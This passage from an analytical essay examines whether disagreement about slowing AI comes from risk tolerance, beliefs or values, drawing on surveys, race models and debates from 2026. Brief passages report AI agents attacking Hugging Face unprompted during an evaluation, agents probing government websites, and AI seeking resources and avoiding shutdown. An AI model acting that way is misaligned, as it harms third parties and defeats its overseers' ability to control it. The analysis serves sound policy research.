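The last two columns are identical. People who have more to lose and people who give losses extra weight both agree with everyone else when the gain is certain, and become more opposed as the gain becomes less likely. Women's greater exposure to job losses would therefore explain the experiment's results just as well as risk aversion would.

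Researchers could separate attitude to risk from exposure to job losses by asking people to choose between a certain gain of 300 jobs and a 30 percent chance of gaining 1,000, with no losses in either case. The average gain is the same for both options. If women still chose the certain gain more often than men, that would be better evidence that women and men differ in their attitude to risk.

Some evidence suggests that women's use of AI depends more on their beliefs about its effects on society than on personal caution. In *Why Women Don't Trust AI*, Cox describes an Oxford study of about 8,000 people in the UK that attributes women's lower use of generative AI largely to worries about its effects on society, such as job losses and misinformation. Women who expected AI to be good for society used it much more. But the study measured use, and people may use a technology while wanting its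 development slowed.

### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

The closest look at why people disagree about existential risk from AI is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The concerned group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

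The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read background material, made forecasts and debated in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the one used so far because it excludes a future in which billions of people live permanently under AI control.

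| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI better than humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The debate caused little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem.

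The two groups agreed far more about the next thousand years than about this century. The very bad outcomes in the table included extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in well-being. The sceptics mostly thought that AI would take much longer to surpass humans in every respect, that killing everyone would remain difficult and that society would respond to the dangers. Someone who expects the danger to come mainly after several centuries has less reason to slow development now, because a delay of a few years would remove little of it.

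The groups also looked to different evidence. Participants searched for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. The question that would narrow the disagreement most was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet participants' forecasts implied that the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap. If evaluators did find those abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1 percent.

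The sceptics did not appear to tolerate more risk than the other group. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought the policy response should be the same whether there was a 1 percent or a 25 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die. These are individual remarks, not measured cutoffs, but they suggest that some sceptics would have wanted a strong response if they had shared even a small part of the other group's worry.

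The size of the belief gap also makes it unlikely that risk tolerance explains a disagreement between these groups over whether to build AI. With the values used earlier to illustrate Buchak's theory, an expected utility maximiser would go ahead if the risk were below 9.1 percent. They would therefore go ahead at the sceptic's estimate of 0.12 percent and stop at the concerned person's estimate of 20 percent. If the risk function is a power of p, the sceptic would stop only if the exponent were above 79, but the most cautious attitude Buchak considers reasonable has an exponent of about 2.6. The concerned person would go ahead only if they liked gambles enough to value a coin toss for $100 at more than $74.

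Values could more easily produce agreement. A sceptic who thinks catastrophe is more than about 830 times as bad as success is good, perhaps because they count future generations, would have a cutoff below 0.12 percent and would stop too.

The result does not show how much of the wider disagreement comes from differences in beliefs. Rosenberg and his colleagues recruited people because they disagreed about p(doom), so the participants' beliefs were certain to differ widely. A study of 22 people with the same p(doom) but different views on slowing AI would have found that values, risk tolerance or views on what a delay could achieve mattered most.

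### What experts believe about control

Field's survey of 111 AI experts is less selective in this respect, but it did not measure risk tolerance either. Besides the link between controllability and preferred pace, Field found two clusters of experts, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. About 78 percent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many who disagreed about control still thought the risks deserved attention.

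Only 21 percent of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being shut down. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people more concerned, or people who are already unconcerned may not read about them. The adversarial collaboration gives some reason to doubt the first explanation, because its sceptics spent 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their estimates.

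*Why They Disagree* sorts claims about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. This helps to locate a dispute, but there is no separate category for risk tolerance. Two guests could share every factual and causal premise but differ on whether to accept a 5 percent risk, and a reader might then attribute their disagreement to moral premises. People also seldom state their risk tolerance as a premise, so an analysis of arguments will tend to miss it.

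### How heavily people weigh risks and benefits

Researchers can estimate how much weight people give to risk by asking them to rate many uses of AI. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate 71 scenarios for their likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. They also gave risk about a third as much weight as benefit, while the public gave it about half as much.

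Experts rate AI's benefits higher and its risks lower than the public does, and both differences make them more favourable to AI. Suppose the public rates a scenario 5 for benefit and 6 for risk, while experts rate it 6 and 5. If overall value is benefit minus weighted risk, and both groups give risk the same weight, the scenario has a higher value for experts.

- The public's score is 5 − 6/2 = 2.
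- With the experts' weight and the public's ratings, the score is 5 − 6/3 = 3.
- With the experts' weight and their own ratings, it is 6 − 5/3 = 4.3.

In this invented example, the different weights account for 1 point of the gap and the different ratings for 1.3, so attitudes would matter nearly as much as beliefs. But the weight is only a rough measure of risk tolerance, because a rating of 6 for risk is not a probability. Someone might give the rating little weight because they were thinking of inconvenience, or a lot of weight because they were thinking of deaths.

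The weight people give to a risk also varies with the kind of harm, which a single attitude to risk does not predict. In three survey experiments with Chinese internet users, *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* found that the prospect of losing personal property reduced acceptance of generative AI most, followed by losses to social welfare and then conflicts between technology and ethics. People may accept one danger and reject another because they care more about what the second one threatens, even if they treat all gambles alike.

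*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that people generally expect companies to profit from AI, but few think workers will gain through higher wages or more hiring. A worker who expects the profits to go to others has a small G in the go-ahead rule, and therefore a low cutoff, even if they are not at all risk-averse.

### Perceived risk and support for slowing

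*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, compared the views of AI experts and registered American voters. The voters thought 18 risks from AI were more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and they also wanted slower development. This would fit an explanation based on beliefs about the risks, but the two groups also differ in many other ways, including what they stand to gain from AI.

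In *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), Justin Bullock and colleagues analysed a nationally representative survey of Americans from 2023. People who saw greater risks from AI were more likely to support slowing its development and banning some advanced systems. Support for regulation was higher among people who trusted the government and lower among those who trusted AI companies.

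Trust can affect support for slowing AI without changing anyone's tolerance for risk. A person who trusts companies may expect them to find and fix dangerous flaws, and so see less risk in going ahead. A person who trusts the government may expect regulators to use a delay well, and so think slowing would reduce the risk more.

Surveys like these can't show whether beliefs cause support for restrictions, but an experiment on AI in education provides some evidence. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* reports on 993 respondents, about half of whom read that unrestricted AI tools could erode quantitative skills. Both groups initially thought AI improved those skills. Afterwards, the group that read the information thought the tools did harm in the long run.

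The information increased support for collective restrictions but had almost no effect on people's own demand for the tools. Because the groups were formed at random, their attitudes to risk should have been similar, so the information must have caused the difference. A change in beliefs can therefore be enough to make people favour restrictions. The experiment is also a reason not to infer people's views on slowing AI from what they buy or use, because parents may want a limit on everyone and still not want their own child to go without. But the harm was to mathematics skills, and a belief about extinction might affect people differently.

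### Dread and unfamiliar risks

All these comparisons assume that people's beliefs about risk are separate from their attitudes to it. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who studied risk perception from the 1970s, gave good reason to doubt this. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards and found that two qualities explained much of how dangerous each one seemed. One was dread, which was strongest for hazards people thought uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. The other was unfamiliarity, strongest for hazards that were new, invisible or slow to do harm. People wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded most.

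Nuclear power scored high on both qualities. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Yet ordinary people gave nuclear power the lowest figure when Slovic's team asked them how many deaths each would cause in an average year. They ranked it high largely because of the disaster they thought possible in a bad year.

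People who call a technology very risky may be expressing an attitude, by giving extra weight to a rare disaster, rather than predicting that harm is likely. This affects how to read Bullock's result. A question about how risky AI seems can measure both a person's p(doom) and their dread of what might happen, so perceived risk can predict support for slowing AI even if much of the link comes from attitudes. Advanced AI is new, hard to understand and potentially catastrophic, so dread probably has some effect on how people rate its risk.

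Slovic's later work found that people tend to think technologies with high benefits have low risks. In reality, high risks and high benefits often go together, since a dangerous technology that offered little would not last. In a 2000 study, Slovic, Melissa Finucane and colleagues told students about the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power, without mentioning the risks. Learning that the benefits were high tended to lower the students' estimates of the risk. The researchers proposed that people rely on a general feeling of liking or disliking a technology, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic.

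If people judge AI in this way, G and p in the go-ahead rule are not independent. Suppose Ben, who has a cutoff of 1 percent and puts the risk at 5 percent, reads that AI will soon cure several diseases. The news should raise his cutoff by increasing G. If it also makes him feel better about AI and so lowers his estimate of the risk to 3 percent, the same news moves him towards going ahead in two ways. A survey would record that he now thinks AI is less dangerous, even though he has learned nothing about the risk.

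General discomfort with uncertainty may affect beliefs too. Intolerance of uncertainty is psychologists' term for a tendency to find unpredictable outcomes or missing information hard to accept. People with more of it are more likely to interpret incomplete information as threatening, according to research cited in *Utility judgments, risk concerns, and generative AI use intention*. Since most information about future AI is incomplete, two people with different tolerance for uncertainty could reach different estimates from the same evidence.

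### Cultural cognition

The legal scholar Dan Kahan proposed that people tend to accept claims about risk that fit the values of the groups they belong to, a theory known as cultural cognition. For example, people who value markets and individual freedom have a reason to doubt that industry is dangerous, because accepting the danger would support restrictions on it, while those who distrust concentrated wealth have a reason to believe that it is.

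In 2009 Kahan, Slovic and colleagues tested the theory on nanotechnology, about which most Americans knew little. People who received no information had similar views of its risks whatever their cultural values, but those who read the same balanced account of its risks and benefits divided along cultural lines. Kahan later found that Americans with more scientific knowledge and better numerical skills were more divided over climate change. In both cases, people used information to support the conclusion that suited them.

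This theory also offers a different explanation for gender gaps. In 1994 James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported that white American men rated a range of hazards as less dangerous than white women and non-white men and women did. Most of the difference came from about 30 percent of the white men, who gave especially low ratings and trusted authorities more. If women were just more risk-averse than men, a similar gap between men and women should have appeared among non-white people, but it was much smaller. The result does not show that the same thing happens with AI, but it is a reason not to attribute every gender gap to risk aversion.

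Political attitudes to AI do not yet fit a stable cultural pattern. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2021, found that conservatives saw more risk in medical diagnosis by AI and in driverless cars. The effects were modest. A person one standard deviation more conservative rated the risk of driverless cars 0.22 standard deviations higher, and the difference for AI in general was too small to be statistically reliable. But in the 2026 poll that Labow describes, Democrats were more likely to think AI was developing too fast.

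The two results measure different things, since a driver may distrust driverless cars and still want American laboratories to stay ahead of China. But if the change is real, a general dislike of risk is unlikely to explain it, because conservatives would have had to become much more willing to take risks within a few years. Kahan's theory fits the change more easily, since AI's political meaning may have shifted as people learned more about its uses, its owners and the arguments for restricting it.

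The adversarial collaboration is partly consistent with cultural cognition. Capable people argued for weeks without agreeing, and few things would have changed participants' minds more than seeing their own peers change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that when someone whose reasoning people trust changes their mind, people take it as a sign of important new evidence. That is sensible when no one can check every argument, but it also means that a group's members can remain confident largely because the others are.

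### How to separate the causes

Risk tolerance may still matter. The PNAS Nexus study uses a lottery question to measure general attitudes to risk, but it compares the answers with views on AI at work, not with views on whether AI development should slow down. *From Locus of Control to Fear* relates intolerance of uncertainty to fear of AI among young Arab adults, and fearing AI is also different from wanting its development slowed. The sample was 74 percent female. Participants were surveyed only once, so the study cannot show whether the intolerance of uncertainty or the fear came first.

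A study that could settle the question would need four measurements for each person:

- Their probability of a specified catastrophe by a specified date, both if development continues at full speed and if it slows.
- How good or bad they think the outcomes are, including whether they count future generations and how much they expect to benefit personally.
- Their risk tolerance, from several gambles that have nothing to do with AI, such as lotteries and medical decisions, along with a choice between known and unknown odds.
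- The pace of development they favour.

A study of whether risk tolerance explains support for slowing AI would need more than one lottery question. In 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues gave more than 1,500 people a large set of risk measures and found that choices between gambles were often inconsistent across tasks and occasions. Such noise makes risk tolerance look less important than it is. If half the variation in a lottery measure is noise, a true correlation of 0.30 with support for slowing AI will appear as about 0.21. People's general descriptions of their willingness to take risks were more stable, so a good study would include those as well.

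Researchers could also hold beliefs fixed by describing a fictional technology and stating its risks, its benefits and what a delay would achieve. A fictional technology would work better than AI because respondents would have no estimates of their own to substitute for the stated ones. Suppose 80 percent of people with a high p(doom) and 30 percent of those with a low one want AI slowed, while 62 and 52 percent of the same groups want the fictional technology slowed. The gap would shrink from 50 points to 10, which would suggest that differing beliefs about AI explain most of it. If the gap shrank only to 45 points, values or risk tolerance would be the better explanation, and the other measurements could show which.

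The same study could test whether attitudes toward risk shape beliefs. After measuring risk tolerance, researchers would ask everyone to estimate p(doom), give them identical new evidence about the technology and ask again. In Buchak's theory, risk aversion does not change a person's probabilities, so risk-averse and risk-tolerant people who started with the same estimate and interpreted the evidence the same way should revise it by the same amount. If the risk-averse people consistently ended up with higher estimates, some of the disagreement about p(doom) in surveys would reflect differences in risk tolerance.

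## Competition between developers with different risk tolerances

Most of the models so far have a single planner who decides how fast to develop AI. In practice, several companies in at least two countries decide separately, and a company that thinks the risk too high can't stop the others. The pace may therefore depend on the developer who will accept the most risk, not on the average developer.

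### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten developers each consider whether the risk of building a new system is acceptable, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of deciding that it is. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 percent. If they took a majority vote instead, they would go ahead about once in 6,800 decisions. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

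A developer doesn't have to be reckless to take a larger risk than it meant to accept. Suppose the true risk of going ahead is 8 percent and ten developers would each accept a risk of up to 5 percent, so none would go ahead if it knew the true figure. If their estimates are typically off by a factor of about 1.4, each has a 10 percent chance of putting the risk below 5 percent. Any developer that goes ahead will have badly underestimated the danger.

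Differences in risk tolerance have the same effect even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose five developers all correctly put the risk at 4 percent, and their cutoffs are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10 percent. A developer with the average cutoff of 3.6 percent would hold back, but the one with the 10 percent cutoff goes ahead. As with Ann and Ben, new evidence would change this decision only if it raised their estimate of the risk above 10 percent.

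A cautious developer can do little about this alone. If one of the original ten withdraws, the chance that someone goes ahead falls only from 65 to 61 percent. To bring it down to 10 percent, all ten would have to go ahead only if their own risk estimate was below 3.4 percent, instead of 5 percent.

The 65 percent figure assumes ten independent decisions, but the frontier has fewer than ten companies. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judged that two American companies dominated it, and with two developers the chance is 19 percent. Companies also see much of the same evidence, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance further. On the other hand, people who think the risk is too high rarely start AI companies, and some resign from them. Those who remain probably have lower estimates of the risk or higher cutoffs than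 experts in general.

### How much caution a lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how developers in a race choose how careful to be. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI is safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s wins. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed safely, and when e is 1, it considers that outcome as bad as a disaster.

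Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and one leads by Δ. If the leader takes precautions s, the follower can win only by taking less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth s × (1 − e). The leader stays ahead as long as the follower would rather lose than win so dangerously. The most careful the leader can be is therefore

s = Δ / e

or 1 if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader takes 40 percent of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

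This formula uses the follower's enmity, and the follower's risk tolerance also matters. The next table keeps the lead at 0.2 and adds a follower who uses Buchak's squared function, which gives extra weight to the worst outcome.

| Follower's enmity | Chance of disaster if the follower maximises expected utility | Chance of disaster if the follower uses the squared function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
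| 0.5 | 60% | 32% |
| 0.75 | 73% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |

A cautious leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, unless it is willing to lose. The race is safer when the follower is cautious, because such a follower would rather come second than win with a dangerous system. In the last row, the follower's caution has no effect because it considers coming second as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the race is more dangerous when the teams know each other's skills and their own. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and skills drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither knows either team's skill, each takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both know both skills, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is a third of those possible on average, and the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent.

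### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the economist David Tan argues that once a race is under way, the risk of a catastrophe does not deter everyone, however large the catastrophe would be. Tan considers two players competing for a prize that goes entirely to the first to deploy advanced AI. A catastrophe would harm both equally, whoever caused it.

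In Tan's model, the value of the prize fluctuates over time, but a single decision is enough to show the argument. In this example, the prize is worth 10, deployment costs 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. The table shows the expected result for one player.

| | Catastrophe costs each player 100 | Catastrophe costs each player 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy first | −13 | −193 |
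| Let the rival deploy first | −20 | −200 |

A player who deploys first is better off by 7 than one who lets the rival deploy first, however large the loss from a catastrophe. Yet both players would be better off if neither deployed. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss, and shows that this region grows with the size of the catastrophe. In this example, it covers prizes worth 1.25 to 26 if the loss from a catastrophe is 100, and 1.25 to 251 if the loss is 1,000.

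Risk aversion hardly changes the decision. The squared function reduces the advantage of deploying first from 7 to 5.4, because it gives less weight to the chance of winning the prize, but the catastrophe still cancels out. If the risk function is a power of p, a player would hold back only with an exponent above 10, far beyond Buchak's limit of reasonable caution. Two players who greatly feared a catastrophe could therefore still race.

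The argument assumes that a developer cannot reduce the total danger by holding back. If both players deployed and each system carried an independent 20 percent risk, the second deployment would raise the total risk from 20 to 36 percent. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 100, this extra danger would outweigh the prize. A worse catastrophe also gives players a stronger reason to hurry if they think they are more careful than their rivals. A developer who puts the risk from its own system at 18 percent and from its rival's at 20 percent expects to gain about 2 more from deploying first if the loss is 100, and about 20 more if it is 1,000.

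Tan contrasts the model with a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to start racing. If the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first, mutual restraint is stable because neither player gains by breaking it. The two results differ because Tan's players assume that the rival will go ahead.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make whoever deploys a dangerous system liable for the damage. If the liability equals the players' combined loss, a player deploys only when the prize is worth the risk to both. The second is to share the prize. In the example above, a player would have no reason to deploy first if the loser received at least 44 percent of the prize.

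Tan argues that the threat of paying damages for a survivable disaster also deters deployments that might kill everyone, because developers can't know in advance whether a failure would be survivable. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so this deterrent works only if developers think survivable disasters are likely enough to make the expected payment large.

### Stopping only if a rival stops

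At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and examine why agreement is hard.

Their model has two identical firms that advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, and depends only on how far the leading firm has gone. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the next step would raise a firm's profits by 3 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, the firm continues regardless of what its rival does. If the step would raise profits by 1 percent and carries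 a 2 percent risk, the firm wants to stop, provided its rival stops too.

When each firm immediately sees that the other has stopped scaling, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the gain from continuing alone. A firm that stops there knows its rival will have no reason to continue. This point can still be far too dangerous for everyone else, because the firms consider only their own lost profits.

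The firms in the model do not differ in caution. Suppose instead that they do, and that a month's work raises profits by 5 percent at first and by 0.1 percentage points less each month after that, with a constant disaster risk of 1 percent a month. A firm that weighs losses and gains equally wants to stop after 40 months, and one that gives disaster double weight wants to stop after 30. The total risk would be 26 percent if both firms were cautious, but if only one is, the other continues to month 40 and the risk rises to 33 percent. The cautious firm can't reduce that risk by stopping early, so it may as well continue too and keep its share of the profits. An observer could not then tell from the firms' behavior which one was cautious.

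Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, each firm may race because it expects the other to, and disaster is then certain. With shorter delays, both eventually stop, but each wants to stop second, so they go too far. Knowing whether a rival has stopped therefore makes the race safer, while knowing a rival's skill makes it more dangerous in Armstrong's model.

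A developer's pace also depends partly on what it believes about its rivals' risk tolerance. Suppose each of two firms thinks the other might never stop, perhaps because it sees no danger. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes, even if both would prefer to stop. If trust is high, they are very likely to stop. At levels in between, either can happen, and detecting sooner whether a rival is still racing can make matters worse before it makes them better, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

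### Caution as a reason for speed

So far the cautious player has been the one who most wants to avoid a disaster caused by AI. But a person can also fear what a rival would do with advanced AI. Suppose two officials, Finn and Gita, agree on these forecasts.

| | If their country races | If it slows |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control of AI | 30% | 20% |
| An authoritarian rival wins | 5% | 10% |
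| Safe success | 65% | 70% |

Finn and Gita both value safe success at 10. Finn thinks the rival's victory is the worst outcome, worth 0, and values loss of control at 4.5. Gita thinks loss of control is the worst outcome, worth 0, and values the rival's victory at 4.5.

If Finn and Gita maximise expected utility, both prefer to slow down, Finn by 7.90 to 7.85 and Gita by 7.45 to 6.73. If they use the squared function instead, Gita prefers slowing down more strongly, by 5.58 to 4.53, but Finn prefers to race, by 6.39 to 6.34. Risk aversion moves them in opposite directions because each gives extra weight to a different worst outcome.

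A Finn who also expected to control whatever AI his country built would have a stronger case for racing. But in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that it is not obvious the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to override every other source of national strength. He also thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how an advantage in AI models would become military domination. Bauschard doesn't think the United States can simply stop while China continues, but someone who accepts his doubts should put less weight on a Chinese victory.

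### What people gave as their reasons in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress for two reasons, both about probability. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

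He also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. His higher estimate of how much a delay would improve safety could explain this shift without any change in his risk tolerance.

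The essay linked its main phrase to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of frontier laboratories. Employees who call for a slower pace instead of resigning may think one person's departure would change little while rival companies continue, or they may think the risk is acceptable if developers take more time. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of their risk tolerance.

Sam Altman responded, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In that response he did not say how likely he thought a disaster was or how much risk he would accept, though he had judged elsewhere that the extra safety was worth the slower pace.

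Some critics suspected a commercial motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company gains if everyone stops where they are. But Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, also supported the proposal, so Anthropic's lead can't explain all the support for it.

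Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. His reason is a belief about how likely a company is to manage the danger by itself. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to doubt that separate decisions are enough, even if Meta decides carefully.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei used a similar argument for legislation in November, writing that voluntary standards were not enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites a precedent for restraint, by scientists over early genetic engineering in 1975, but also a precedent against it, when Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max under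 pressure to catch up with Airbus.

### The pauses and the pledge

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. The Associated Press reported that it paused training of its latest models in September, after its agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI cited new evidence of danger and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI had a new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December.

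When Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, it also held back general releases of new frontier models. The training delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had caused it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he thought leading American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about 15 percent of a nine-month lead over a Chinese one. Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

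The fear of rivals is clearest in a change Anthropic made in February. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor. A company can make this change without becoming more willing to take risks. It only has to conclude, as Tan's players do, that stopping would not remove the danger if a rival continued. But the change also gives rivals another reason to hurry, because they can prevent a pause by catching up.

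Anthropic treats recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, in much the same way. After training a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model to improve later models' capabilities. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if disaster is six generations of models away, the 14-day wait would delay it by only 84 days. On the same assumption, the wait Amodei proposes would delay it by 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that he had said could greatly reduce the risk.

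Häggström objects that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Amodei does not believe Anthropic is on that track. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster and says that the right choices can make the risks very small. They therefore disagree mainly about how likely disaster is, but also about whether a company's duty to hold back depends on what its rivals do, which is a question of values.

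### Governments as rivals

Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". This is a claim about rivals and the stakes of losing to them. In Armstrong's model, it corresponds to an enmity close to 1, where even a risk-averse follower races. His statement does not show that he would accept a high risk of losing control of AI, because he might think that risk is small.

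Amodei also fears rivals, but he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to slow down, provided it keeps advanced chips from China. His disagreement with Trump is therefore partly about how much of its lead the country would lose by slowing down. The disagreement could end if China caught up, even if neither man changed his values or his risk tolerance.

Trust between the two countries was low. Alberto writes that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. To build trust within the industry, Amodei mainly proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether a company keeps its commitments. That would shorten the delays in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of this access. But evaluators inside American companies could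 not tell the US government whether a Chinese laboratory had stopped, and Amodei acknowledges that compliance abroad would be hard to verify.

US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, and Casar called for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams. His reason is that he believes humans could not control such a system. If that were certain, someone with almost any risk tolerance would want to ban it, so his position is not evidence that his own tolerance is unusually low.

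### Stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, safety advocates argued about what one company should do if its rivals would not slow down. Häggström supports a strategy called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Scott Alexander opposes making SURA the priority. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he said his first choice is a pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety.

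Alexander also wants to keep open a third option, which he calls plan C. Under it, the more careful companies would build powerful AI as quickly as possible, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this amounts to openly nationalist racing, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build a dangerous technology first. If both sides in a race think this way, at least one is wrong about being the more careful, and both have a reason to speed up.

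Armstrong's model gives some support to plan C, because a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's model does not, because the danger in it comes from development, so a leader that moves further ahead brings the danger closer. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a company can keep a powerful system under control while making it safe. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that this is difficult, since the agents carried it out during an evaluation.

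The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He rejects Amodei's hope that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by competing successfully. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says that a company at the front also induces others to race, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can influence others without leading, but thinks a leader has more influence.

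In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving suggests that a company pause its work on capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if no rival follows. If the pause were a mistake, the company would lose only a limited amount of time, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can't restart after a mistaken stop.

Whether a company should pause in the hope that rivals will follow depends on how likely they are to do so. Suppose success with AI has a value of 1, extinction has a value of −19, and a joint pause would cut the probability of extinction by 2 percentage points. The joint pause is then worth 0.4. If a failed pause would lose 0.02 through delay, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that rivals follow is above about 5 percent. Now suppose the company also believes that a failed pause would add 1 percentage point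 to the chance of a rival's victory, which it considers as bad as extinction. The loss from a failed pause rises to 0.22, and the chance that rivals follow must be above about 35 percent.

Irving doubts that a conditional pause is always easier to obtain than an unconditional one. Under a conditional pause, a company would have to decide whether its rivals had really paused, and he thinks companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

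## Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

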